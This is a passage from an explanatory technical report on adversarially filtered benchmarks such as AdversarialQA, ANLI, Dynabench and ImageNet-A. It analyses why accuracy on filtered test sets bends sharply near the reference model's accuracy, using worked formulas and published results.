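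The writer asked a question and highlighted the answer. Bartolo and colleagues compared the model's answer with the highlighted one using F1, a score for the overlap between two sets of words, and counted any score above 40% as a match. If the writer highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City", F1 would be 80% and the writer would have to try again.

They then retrained each reference model ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The last two columns show how often the original and the retrained models gave exactly the right answer on the development questions.

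| Reference model | Questions that beat it | Human F1 | Original model | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 78.5% | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| BERT | 47.1% | 76.9% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 73.7% | 0.0% | 15.7% |

The retrained models were no better than the originals, yet BERT's score rose by almost 20 points. About a fifth of the questions that beat BERT therefore did so because of chance in one training run. A score of 15% or 20% on such a set doesn't show that a new model is better than the reference model. Most of the difficulty remained after retraining, though. For comparison, RoBERTa gives exactly the right answer to 87% of ordinary SQuAD questions.

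On ImageNet-A, a retrained ResNet-50 gained only about 2 points. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but ImageNet-A's stricter selection rule may explain part of the contrast, since a human-written question had to fool only one network once.

### How writers change the pool

Unlike a filter, writers can adapt to the reference model. They see its answers as they work, so they can learn which tricks fool it and reuse them in many examples. The pool of examples then depends on the model even before anyone filters it.

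ANLI shows signs that writers exploited a model's weaknesses, but the signs are hard to interpret. In the examples that a linguist studied, reasoning about numbers, mostly dates and ages, appeared in 38% of those from round 1 and 32% of those from round 2, but was much rarer in round 3. Writers may have found that BERT was bad at arithmetic. The source texts could also explain the pattern, because Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates and round 3 used other sources too.

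In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write reading comprehension questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model called ELECTRA, or questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Workers earned 75 cents for five questions, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay.

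The table compares three samples of 1,130 questions by their first word. The middle column shows a random sample of all the questions people wrote while trying to fool BERT, including those it answered correctly.

| First word | No model present | All attempts to fool BERT | Successful attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

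The number of "when" questions first fell from 148 to 103 because the writers changed what they asked. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at questions about dates and that writers noticed and stopped asking them. The number then fell to 50 because BERT could answer many of the remaining questions. Filtering an ordinary pool of questions would produce only the second kind of drop.

A few writers wrote puzzles about the text itself, although the instructions forbade it. One writer asked for the number in the passage that was one digit less than the largest number. The checkers removed most of these questions.

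#### Does training on these examples help?

Kaushik and colleagues also compared models trained on adversarial questions with models trained on the same number of ordinary ones. Training on adversarial questions helped on other adversarial tests. For example, on the AdversarialQA questions written against RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% for one trained on ordinary questions.

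Training on ordinary questions usually led to better scores on 12 other reading comprehension datasets, and BERT did significantly better on nine of them. On biomedical questions, BERT scored 35.1% after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it. The main exception was DROP, a dataset whose writers had also tried to defeat a model.

Adversarial questions therefore seem to share features that ordinary questions lack, and a model can get better at these questions without getting better at reading in general. Training on random samples of all the attempts usually gave better results than training only on the attempts that fooled the model.

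### Repeated rounds

A fixed set such as ANLI stops being difficult once models surpass the reference model, so Kiela and colleagues proposed to keep replacing it. On their website, Dynabench, people write examples against current models, and each new round uses stronger models. It began with four tasks, including natural language inference and hate speech detection. Other people confirmed that the writers had fooled the models in 33 to 44% of examples.

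In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) agreed that existing tests had become too easy but objected to fixing this by collecting examples that a model gets wrong. They argued that a test should cover all the skills a task requires, and that selecting only a model's failures can remove every example of a skill the model already has. A later model could then lose that skill without its score dropping.

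Bowman and Dahl also warned that tests built from a reference model's failures reward other models for being different from it. Suppose the reference model and a rival each answer 90 of 100 candidate examples correctly, with no failures in common. The ten examples that the reference model failed become the test, so it scores 0% and the equally accurate rival scores 100%. They preferred larger and more carefully labelled ordinary tests, perhaps with occasional contests in which people try to fool several systems.

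The Dynabench paper appeared in the same month and discusses similar worries, though not as a direct reply. Kiela and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may be unnatural. They recommend testing models on every earlier round as well as on good fixed test sets, which would reveal whether a model had lost a skill. They also recommend using several kinds of model as the reference, and a fourth round of ANLI already used two. This makes it harder for a rival model to gain just by being different from the reference, but cannot rule that out. They admit that they cannot account for future models, and assume without any guarantee that a varied group of reasonably good current models is a close enough substitute. Adversarial examples also cost more, at about $1.00 each for ANLI compared with $0.50 for SNLI.

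#### Do the rounds keep producing better models?

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies this question mathematically. In its simplest setting, developers train a model whose error rate on the current data is at most ε. Annotators then find the model's mistakes on the real task, and the organisers add them to the data for the next round, giving each round's mistakes the same weight as the starting data. The final answer is a majority vote of all the models. The setting is optimistic because it assumes that annotators find every mistake and that a perfect model exists.

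Three rounds reduce the error from about ε to about ε². The reasoning is simplest if the starting data already represents the task:

1. The first model is wrong on at most a share ε of the task.
2. Those mistakes make up half of the second model's data. Its total error is at most ε, so it is wrong on at most 2ε of them, and both models are wrong together on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of the task.
3. By the same argument, the first and third models are wrong together on at most 3ε², and the second and third on at most 6ε².
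4. The vote fails only where at least two models are wrong, so its error is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε².

If each model has an error of 1%, the vote's error is at most 0.11%.

More rounds may not help. After 100 rounds, the mistakes from any one round make up only about 1% of the mix, so a model with 1% error could get all of them wrong again. Shirali and colleagues prove that the vote's error can remain at ε²/8 or more, however many rounds there are. In their simulations with CIFAR-10 and SNLI, the error levelled off above zero even though a perfect score was possible. A more elaborate design with nine rounds of annotation can reduce the error to about ε³. Wrong labels make this worse, because the later rounds fill up with them and no model can learn random labels.

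These results show that progress can stall, but not how soon it does in practice. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had people write natural language inference examples over 20 rounds. One group wrote without a model, another against a fixed RoBERTa, and a third against a RoBERTa that trained on the new examples after each round. The test set contained almost 1,000 statements that researchers had written without a model.

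For the first four rounds, the ordinary examples produced the most accurate models. By round 20, the examples written against the updated RoBERTa did, and models trained on them made 26% fewer errors than models trained on ordinary examples. Kaushik and colleagues studied only one round, which may be why they found so little benefit. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 because accuracy was levelling off. They also used only ten passages, so each group wrote about 1,100 statements per passage, whereas ANLI has about 16. The advantage might take far more than 20 rounds to appear on a wider range of texts.

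## The measured bend in accuracy on filtered sets

Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-A follows a curve with a "knee" rather than the straight line that other shifted test sets follow. The knee is the point, near the reference model's standard accuracy, where the curve turns from flat to steep.

### The knee at ResNet-50

Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 categories for most of their 204 ImageNet models. On the full 1,000 categories, accuracy ranged from 31.9%, for a network trained on blurred pictures, to 88.3%. ResNet-50, the reference model, scored 76.1%.

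Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary photographs scored close to chance level (0.5% with 200 categories) on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra point on the ordinary photographs came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-V2, the unfiltered copy of ImageNet, it came with only about 1.1 extra points.

Part of this steepness comes from the horizontal axis. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal photographs of these 200 categories, so the whole rise in filtered-set accuracy has to fit into roughly the last ten points of the axis. A rise from 0 to 90% over ten points would average 9 points of filtered-set accuracy for each point on the axis. Taori and colleagues therefore also plotted the results against accuracy on all 1,000 categories, where ResNet-50 is about 24 points below 100%, and concluded that the restriction to 200 categories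 had not skewed their results.

A single straight line fitted to this curve would run above the models near the bend and below those at either end, so ResNet-50 would look fragile and the strongest networks would look robust just because of the curve's shape. Taori and colleagues fitted two lines on logit axes, one on each side of ResNet-50's accuracy. They calculated each model's effective robustness, its distance from the usual trend, using the line on its side. They put the bend at ResNet-50 because the test set was filtered against that network, so they assumed the bend's position and didn't test it.

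Their collection also included many ResNet-50 variants with changes to the training data or design, often meant to improve robustness. These changes made little difference to accuracy on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues attribute most of the knee to the filtering itself. The reason is simple arithmetic, covered in the next section.

They also concluded that adversarial filtering "does not necessarily lead to harder distribution shifts". Accuracy drops much further on ImageNet-A than on unfiltered sets such as ImageNet-V2, but the drop shrinks much faster with better models. If a hard shift is one that remains difficult as models improve, ImageNet-V2 is the harder of the two.

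### A plot of 962 models

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, made the same comparison with 962 models from public libraries. Many of the models below 80% on ImageNet scored almost zero on ImageNet-A, and 801 of the 962 scored below 30%. Above 80% on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose rapidly.

The 80% figure describes where the climb becomes obvious, not a fitted break, so it is compatible with a knee at 76%. The 83% share of low scores depends on which networks the libraries contain, and many of them were trained only on ImageNet. That share is therefore weak evidence of how hard ImageNet-A is for a typical new model.

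Peychev and colleagues suggest that the main driver of the climb is the number of parameters, the values a network adjusts during training. Their plot can't establish this, because larger networks often differ from smaller ones in other ways, such as the amount of training data.

### How the axes change the bend

The bend looks much sharper on linear axes than on logit or probit axes. Three hypothetical models illustrate the size of this difference. Model P is weaker than the reference model, Q is similar to it, and R is stronger.

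| Model | Standard accuracy | Filtered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 0.5% |
| Q | 76% | 2% |
| R | 88% | 70% |

The next table gives the slopes of the lines from P to Q and from Q to R when both axes use the same scale.

| Scale | Slope from P to Q | Slope from Q to R | Second slope ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.09 | 5.7 | 60 |
| Probit | 1.2 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Logit | 1.9 | 5.6 | 3 |

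On ordinary axes, the line from P to Q looks flat, so a reader who sees only that plot might think P and Q are equally bad, even though Q solves four times as many examples. On the two stretched scales, the line has a visible slope. The bend remains on all three scales, so changing the axes cannot turn these results into a straight line.

The stretching also magnifies random error. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images, so a model with 0.5% accuracy gets about 38 of them right. The 95% margin of sampling error is about 0.16 points at that accuracy, compared with 1.1 points at 50%. But the error bar at 0.5% is about seven times as long as the one at 50% on a logit axis, and about four times as long on a probit axis.

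The problem gets worse as accuracy approaches zero. On a logit axis, a model that gets two images right instead of one moves as far as a model that improves from 50% to 67%. A score of exactly zero can't be plotted on a logit or probit axis, because both transforms send it to minus infinity. This is awkward for a filtered set, where the reference model scores zero or close to it.

The slope to the left of the knee is unreliable because it depends heavily on a few images. If P had scored 1% instead of 0.5%, the logit slope from P to Q would have been 0.9 instead of 1.9. The slope to the right is much less sensitive to a few images.

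### Fast progress on text

Accuracy also rose quickly on the video-caption test SWAG. Two months after SWAG's release, BERT raised the best accuracy from 59% to 86%, slightly above the 85% that Taori and colleagues quote for a human expert. They take this as further evidence that a filtered test can be hard only for the kind of model that existed when its designers built it.

However, two scores are not enough to locate a bend in a curve, and the SWAG scores have no standard accuracy to plot them against. Adversarial NLI allows a closer comparison because MNLI can serve as its standard test. On the first round of Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa's lead over BERT is almost 12 points for each point of its lead on MNLI, though BERT's forced score of zero exaggerates this slope. The slope on ImageNet-A is at least 8.

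### ImageNet-A scores in 2025 and 2026

The best scores on ImageNet-A are now above 90% and come from image-text models, which learn from billions of web pictures and their captions. These models can classify "zero-shot", without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, by comparing a photograph with phrases such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and choosing the best match.

*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PE, a family of image-text models from Meta, and compared it with earlier models. The table lists some of the zero-shot results in order of ImageNet accuracy. B, L and G are the small, medium and large versions of PE.

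| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP B | 76.2% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| PE B | 78.4% | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| SigLIP L | 82.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| PE L | 83.5% | 77.9% | 89.0% |
| DFN-H+ | 84.3% | 78.3% | 79.6% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 85.0% | 79.8% | 90.5% |
| PE G | 85.4% | 80.2% | 92.6% |
| BASIC | 85.7% | 80.6% | 85.6% |
| CoCa | 86.3% | 80.7% | 90.2% |

The highest score, 92.6%, is slightly above the roughly 90% that ImageNet-A's creators estimated for their own graduate students. PE is from April 2025 but is still competitive. In November 2026, *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that PE L, without seeing any labelled examples, matched the best published methods for learning new categories from a few examples. Small differences between zero-shot scores mean little, because accuracy depends strongly on how the category names are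 worded, as *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) points out.

These results support Taori and colleagues' conclusion about which shift is harder. A ResNet-50's accuracy drops about 12 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. The accuracy of a retrained ResNet-50 that was not used in the filtering drops about 74 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-A. PE G loses 5 points on ImageNet-V2 but scores 7 points higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet.

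Accuracy on ImageNet-A also rises steeply within one family of models. From PE B to PE L, accuracy rises by 5.1 points on ImageNet, 6.2 on ImageNet-V2 and 26.6 on ImageNet-A. PE L uses larger images, which may account for some of the gain. From PE L to PE G, accuracy rises by 1.9 points on ImageNet and by only 3.6 on ImageNet-A, because PE L already scores close to the maximum.

#### Models that don't fit the knee

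SigLIP B scores 45.1%. Its ImageNet accuracy is almost the same as ResNet-50's, so the curve from 2020 would put it at the knee, with a score of a few percent at most. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports 44.5% for a small version of OpenAI's image-text model CLIP, whose ImageNet accuracy of only 64.4% is well to the left of the knee.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's own examples and the zero-shot models didn't, so the same ImageNet accuracy may be a greater achievement for them. The gap is still far too large to ignore. The position of the knee describes networks trained in roughly the same way as the reference model, and ImageNet accuracy alone does not determine how accurate a different kind of model will be on the filtered set.

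Image-text models also differ a lot. DFN-H+ is slightly more accurate than PE L on ImageNet but 9.4 points less accurate on ImageNet-A. Size doesn't explain such gaps either. The image-processing part of PE L has 0.3 billion parameters and that of EVA-18B has 17.5 billion, but at the same image resolution they score 89.0% and 88.9% on ImageNet-A. PE L did benefit indirectly from a bigger network, because Bolya and colleagues trained it to imitate the larger PE G. A short period of extra training on captioned videos raised PE G's accuracy by 1.4 points on ImageNet-A but only 0.2 on ImageNet.

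### Why a model can score higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet

Four of the nine models in the table score higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet. The two scores come from different tasks, so this doesn't show that photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 are easier for these models than ordinary ones.

The ImageNet score covers 1,000 categories, some of which overlap, such as "tusker" (an animal with tusks) and "African elephant". ImageNet-A's 200 categories are easier to tell apart, and Peychev and colleagues confirmed that overlapping categories cause very few of the errors on it.

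ImageNet's labels are also less reliable than ImageNet-A's. About a fifth of ImageNet's images show more than one kind of object, but each has only one label. Peychev and colleagues describe a photograph labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence, so a model that answers "barn" gets no credit. They cite earlier research that found more than 5.8% of the labels in the validation set were wrong. When any object shown counts as a correct answer, the best models score over 95% on ImageNet. ImageNet-A's hand-checked images each show a single object, so a good model loses far fewer points to bad labels there.

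Testing the same models with linear probes instead shows how much ImageNet's labelling matters. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced another image model from Meta, used this method. In a linear probe, the network stays fixed, and a simple classifier learns from ImageNet's training photographs to turn the network's output into one of ImageNet's categories.

| Model | ImageNet, zero-shot | ImageNet-A, zero-shot | ImageNet, linear probe | ImageNet-A, linear probe |
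|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE G | 85.4% | 92.6% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 85.0% | 90.5% | 89.1% | 84.6% |
| DINOv3 | – | – | 88.4% | 86.9% |

With a probe, PE G and SigLIP 2 score about 4 points higher on ImageNet and 4 to 6 points lower on ImageNet-A, and neither does better on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet any more. This is probably because the probe learns ImageNet's labelling habits, such as which of two objects the label tends to name. Those habits help on other ImageNet photographs but not on images with a single object. The two papers' tests may also have differed in other details, so labelling habits may not explain all of the change.

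DINOv3 can't classify zero-shot in this way because it learned from images without captions. It still scored 86.9% on ImageNet-A, so a model doesn't need captions to do well on that test. Some other models in the same comparison had similar ImageNet scores but did much worse on ImageNet-A. AIMv2, for example, learned from text and scored 87.9% on ImageNet but 74.5% on ImageNet-A.

A fair test of whether the filtered photographs are still harder would compare them with ordinary photographs of the same 200 categories, which Taori and colleagues used for their horizontal axis. Today's best models are much stronger than the classifiers that already reached 90% accuracy on the ordinary photographs, so they probably still score at least slightly higher there than on ImageNet-A.

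## Why removing a model's successes bends the curve

Most of the knee comes from arithmetic. Suppose a candidate pool has 1,000 photographs and the reference model identifies 800 of them. The filter deletes those 800, so the reference model scores 0% on the remaining 200. A second model identifies 700 of the original 1,000. It also scores 0% if all 700 are among the deleted photographs, but it scores 100% if they include all 200 that remain. Its score depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the reference model's.

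### A formula for filtered accuracy

Let r be the reference model's accuracy on the pool and a the second model's accuracy on the pool. Let d be the share of the pool that the second model gets right and the reference model gets wrong. The filter leaves a share 1 − r of the pool, and the second model is right on d of it, so

filtered accuracy = d / (1 − r)

This is exact if the filter removes every example that the reference model gets right and nothing else.

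If the two models make mistakes independently, the second model is as accurate on the reference model's failures as on everything else. Then d = a(1 − r), and filtered accuracy equals a. The filter then lowers only the reference model's score, and every other model stays on the diagonal.

The result is very different for ordered models, where a more accurate model solves everything that a less accurate one solves. If a is at most r, the reference model solves everything the second model solves, so the filter deletes all of the second model's successes and d is zero. If a is greater than r, the second model solves everything the reference model solves plus a further share a − r. Therefore

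filtered accuracy = max(0, (a − r) / (1 − r))

On a graph, this is a flat line at zero up to a = r, then a straight line with slope 1/(1 − r) that reaches 100% at a = 1. The slope is 5 when r = 80% and 10 when r = 90%, so with a more accurate reference model the climb starts later and is steeper. As long as pool accuracy rises with standard accuracy, the corner appears at the reference model's standard accuracy, where the knee is.

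The table shows three models evaluated on a test set filtered against a reference model with r = 80%. The middle row is a different model that was as accurate as the reference model before filtering. The reference model itself always scores zero on the filtered set.

| Accuracy on the pool | Independent mistakes | Ordered models | 3% of the pool against the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0% | 15% |
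| 80% | 80% | 0% | 15% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 65% |

In the last column, the less accurate model of each pair solves 30 photographs (3% of the pool of 1,000) that the more accurate one gets wrong. The 70% model therefore gets 30 of the 200 survivors right, or 15%. The 90% model misses 30 of the reference model's 800 successes, so the filter deletes 770 of its 900 successes. The other 130 are among the 200 survivors, which gives 65%. The 3% disagreement adds 15 points because the filter magnifies it by the same factor of 5.

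The ordered line is also a lower bound, so no model can score below (a − r)/(1 − r) on a set filtered in this way, however closely its mistakes resemble the reference model's. For example, a 90% model fails on 100 photographs. Even if all 100 are among the 200 photographs that remain after filtering, the model still identifies the other 100 correctly.

The steep climb looks less remarkable when measured by error rate. For ordered models that are more accurate than the reference model, the error rate on the filtered set is (1 − a)/(1 − r), which is the pool error rate multiplied by a constant. If the reference model has a pool error rate of 20% and a new model lowers the pool error rate from 10% to 5%, the error rate on the filtered set falls from 50% to 25%. Accuracy rises by 25 points on the filtered set and only 5 on the pool, but the error rate halves on both.

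### How nearly ordered real models are

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, checked the ordering on 66 ImageNet models. They measured the dominance probability, the probability that the less accurate of two models is right on an example while the more accurate one is wrong. It is zero for ordered models, and it would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% for two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% and independent mistakes. Among the 66 models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

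One reason is that on many images, a less accurate model can't be right where a more accurate one is wrong. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) separates out the "trivial" ImageNet images, which every tested model classifies correctly, and the "impossibles", which none does. Only the remaining images can contribute to a dominance probability.

Mania and Sra also found that the dominance probability shrinks as the gap in accuracy grows. This rounds off the corner of the curve. A model far below the reference model solves almost nothing that the reference model misses, so its accuracy on the filtered test set stays near zero. A model just below the reference model solves more of these examples, so the curve begins to rise before r.

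Measurements by Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, make it possible to calculate the effect for particular models. They compared many networks with a ResNet-50 that was 76.5% accurate on ImageNet, and recorded how often exactly one of the two was right. Call this share e. It consists of d, where only the other network is right, and d − (a − r), where only the ResNet-50 is right. So e = 2d − (a − r), which rearranges to

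d = (e + a − r) / 2

The last two columns of the table are calculations, not published scores. They show what each network would score on ImageNet's own test images after removing every image this ResNet-50 classified correctly.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Exactly one right (e) | Only this network right (d) | Filtered accuracy | If models were ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained again | 76.2% | 8.5% | 4.1% | 17% | 0% |
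| DenseNet-121 | 75.6% | 10.8% | 4.9% | 21% | 0% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 80.9% | 11.5% | 7.9% | 34% | 19% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | 75.5% | 23.0% | 11.0% | 47% | 0% |

If the two ResNet-50s had made mistakes independently, exactly one would have been right on about 36% of images. The real figure was 8.5%, so their mistakes were much closer to identical than to independent. Even so, the second ResNet-50 would score 17% on a test set containing only the images the first got wrong.

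ALIGN, an image-text model from Google, has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as DenseNet-121 but correctly classifies more than twice as many of the images that the ResNet-50 gets wrong. This is how a model such as SigLIP B can match a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet and still score 45% on ImageNet-A. The knee appears only for models that are nearly ordered with respect to the reference model, which image-text models are not.

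### Why other shifts give a straight line

Unfiltered test sets such as ImageNet-V2 usually produce a straight line. Mania and Sra proved a theorem that explains why, provided that the models are ordered on the standard test and the shifted test set is close to the standard one in a particular sense.

Suppose three models have standard accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each solves every example the weaker ones solve. The second model then beats the first on one group of examples, 10% of the test, and the third beats the second on another 10%. A shift changes how common each group is. If both groups grow to 12% of the test, both accuracy gaps grow to 12 points and the three models stay on a line. If one group grows and the other shrinks, the gaps become unequal and the line bends.

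The closeness condition limits how unequal these changes can be. For any three models, consider each pattern of right and wrong answers on which they don't all agree. Let p be the pattern's share of the standard test set and q its share of the shifted one. The condition is

(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂

The constants δ₁ and δ₂ limit the proportional change, and ν₁ and ν₂ allow small additional differences. For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, Mania and Sra found that δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008 were enough. With these values, a pattern that covers 10% of ImageNet must cover between 6.4% and 14.6% of ImageNet-V2.

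The theorem limits how far the middle model can be from the straight line through the other two. Without the small terms that involve ν₁ and ν₂, the limit is

distance ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂) × (m₂ − m₁)(m₃ − m₂) / (m₃ − m₁)

where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the three standard accuracies in increasing order. For models at 60%, 70% and 80%, the full limit with the ImageNet-V2 constants is 5.5 points. Real models are only approximately ordered, so Mania and Sra also searched numerically for the worst case with dominance probabilities of up to 5%. The limit rose to 8.4 points.

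Neither condition is enough on its own. In one example from Mania and Sra, three models are ordered on both tests, but their accuracies change from 60%, 70% and 80% to 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two. In another, the two test sets are as close as ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but the models make independent mistakes on the standard test, and the middle model is 16.3 points from the line.

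#### How filtering breaks the closeness condition

Filtering changes the pool far more than the condition allows. It removes every pattern in which the reference model is right, so q = 0. The other patterns become more common by a factor of 1/(1 − r), or about 4.2 when r = 76%, because the same examples now belong to a smaller set. In the theorem's terms, δ₁ is 1 and δ₂ is r/(1 − r), or about 3.2, compared with 0.31 and 0.38 for ImageNet-V2.

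For ordered models, the bend reaches the theorem's upper limit. Suppose the reference model has 76% accuracy on the pool and two other models have 66% and 86%. On the filtered set, the reference model and the weaker model score zero, and the stronger model scores 10/24, or 42%. A straight line between the weaker and stronger models passes through 21% at a pool accuracy of 76%. The reference model is therefore 21 points below the line, which is the theorem's limit for these three accuracies.

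The curve is straight on either side of the bend. Among models weaker than the reference model, the filter removes every example that distinguishes them, so they all score zero. Among stronger models, it multiplies every accuracy gap by the same factor. Mania and Sra point out that two straight pieces often fit much better than one, and cite Taori and colleagues' two-piece fit to ImageNet-A as an example.

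The theorem assumes that models are similar. Mania and Sra say they don't know whether this similarity comes from shared training data, the types of model people build, or something else.

### The slope on ImageNet-A

For dragonflies, about 11% of the photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded survived the ResNet-50 filter. Using this share as 1 − r gives a slope of 1/0.11, or about 9. Taori and colleagues measured a slope of at least 8 above the knee. The figure of 9 is a rough calculation from the formula, not a published result, and the agreement may be partly luck:

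- Dragonflies are only one of 200 categories, and other categories may have survived at different rates.
- The filter also deleted near misses, so fewer photographs survived than ResNet-50 actually misclassified.
- The horizontal axis of the measured curve is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, while the formula uses accuracy on the candidate pool.

The difference between the axes can change the slope a lot. If pool accuracy rises by s points for each point of accuracy on the horizontal axis, the slope becomes s/(1 − r). On ImageNet-V2, s is about 1.1, but there is no measurement for the pool that ImageNet-A was filtered from. Alternatively, we can set s to 1 and use accuracy on the horizontal axis as r. Ordinary classifiers reach about 90% on normal photographs of the 200 categories, which gives a slope of about 10. On all 1,000 categories, ResNet-50's accuracy is 76%, which gives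 a slope of about 4.

All of these calculations predict a climb several times steeper than the ImageNet-V2 line, but they are too rough to test the formula to within a few points of slope.

### Why weak models score 2% and not 20%

The formula explains the steep climb better than it explains the very low scores to the left of it. Suppose a weaker model is right on 5% of the pool where the reference model is wrong, which is a realistic dominance probability. With r = 76%, it should score 0.05/0.24, or about 21%. This too is a rough estimate, but the networks that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared allow a closer check:

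| Network | Calculated for a plain filter | Measured on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained again | 17% | 2.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 21% | about 2% |

The calculated scores are for ImageNet's own images, and the two studies trained their networks separately, but those differences are unlikely to produce a gap this large. Deleting the photographs that ResNet-50 gets right explains only part of ImageNet-A's difficulty, so other steps in its construction must contribute to it.

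The strict thresholds are the most likely explanation. Another network is most likely to succeed on photographs that a ResNet-50 narrowly misses, and the thresholds remove most of those photographs. The reference model is in effect stronger than a single ResNet-50, because it counts as right if any of 20 predictions is right.

A stronger reference model would also move the knee slightly to the right. The results for ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, hint at this. ResNet-152 is about two points more accurate on ImageNet, so for ordered models a slope of 4 would put it about 8 or 9 points ahead on a filtered set. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 6.1% for ResNet-152 and 2.2% for the new ResNet-50, a lead of only about 4 points. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a single pair of networks.

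Selection by hand must have changed the scores too, but the direction isn't clear. The graduate students made the set easier when they rejected mislabelled photographs, because a model that recognises what such a photograph really shows is marked wrong. Their preference for certain kinds of image may have made the set harder. The limit of 15 photographs for each confusion also changed the mix by removing many examples of the most common mistakes.

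### Random variation and regression to the mean

The second ResNet-50 in these tables has the same design, training data and accuracy as the reference model, and a simple statistical model shows why it still doesn't score zero.

Give each network a score on each example, and count its answer as right when the score is above zero. Assume that the scores follow a bell curve over the pool. The correlation between two networks' scores then measures how far they find the same examples difficult. It is 0 if their difficulties are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When both networks have 50% accuracy on the pool,

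filtered accuracy = 0.5 − arcsin(correlation)/π

The derivation has three steps:

1. Two such scores have opposite signs with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is the correlation. *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) states this result as Sheppard's formula. Stieltjes proposed an equivalent result earlier, according to *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010).
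2. By symmetry, the reference network is the one that is wrong in half of these cases, so d = θ/(2π).
3. Dividing by 1 − r = 0.5 gives θ/π, which equals 0.5 − arcsin(correlation)/π.

| Correlation | Filtered accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% |

Filtered accuracy approaches zero slowly as the correlation approaches 1. When the correlation is already high, reducing its distance from 1 tenfold lowers filtered accuracy by a factor of only about three. Two networks for which almost the same examples are difficult can therefore still have visibly different accuracies on a filtered set.

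#### The retrained copy

Whether a network gets an example right depends partly on its design and training data, and partly on chance, such as its random starting weights. A second training run uses the same design and data, but the chance factors change. The filter selects examples that the first run got wrong, and some of those errors were bad luck. The second run is unlikely to repeat all of the unlucky errors, so it gets some of these examples right.

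The copy is bound to look better on the filtered set because of regression to the mean. When people select cases for an extreme result that was partly chance, a second measurement of the same cases is usually less extreme. The two runs are equally accurate across the whole pool, but the filter keeps the examples the first run got wrong through bad luck and deletes the ones it got right through good luck.

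The retrained models on AdversarialQA, which scored 11 to 20% on questions that their originals all failed, show the same effect.

Chance also matters when several models decide together which questions to keep. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied rules that drop a question when enough models in a group answer it correctly. He proved that a model can't score higher on the questions kept when it votes than on those kept when an outside model votes in its place. The model's vote matters only when the other models are one correct answer short of the threshold, and the question is then kept only if the model gets it wrong.

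Li also measured this penalty on programming tasks that came in two wordings. When the vote used the models' answers to one wording and he scored their answers to the other, the penalty was about a third as large. Most of the penalty therefore depended on the particular answers used in the vote, not on lasting weaknesses. Rewording a task isn't the same as rerunning a model on it, so chance may not explain the whole reduction.

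#### Near misses

Under the same statistical model, a stricter threshold could lower the other network's accuracy much further. At a correlation of 0.9, a filter that deletes only the reference network's correct answers leaves the other network with 14% accuracy. If the filter also deletes near misses, keeping an example only when the reference network's score is at least half a standard deviation below zero, the other network's accuracy falls to about 4%. With a margin of one full standard deviation, it falls to about 0.4%.

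A moderate margin is therefore enough to produce the gap between the calculated accuracy of 17 to 21% and the measured 2% on ImageNet-A. The calculation doesn't show that the 15% confidence limit and the ten crops amount to a margin that large.

#### The shape of the whole curve

The model also gives the whole curve for networks of different accuracies. The next table assumes a reference network with 80% accuracy on the pool, a correlation of 0.9, and no margin for near misses.

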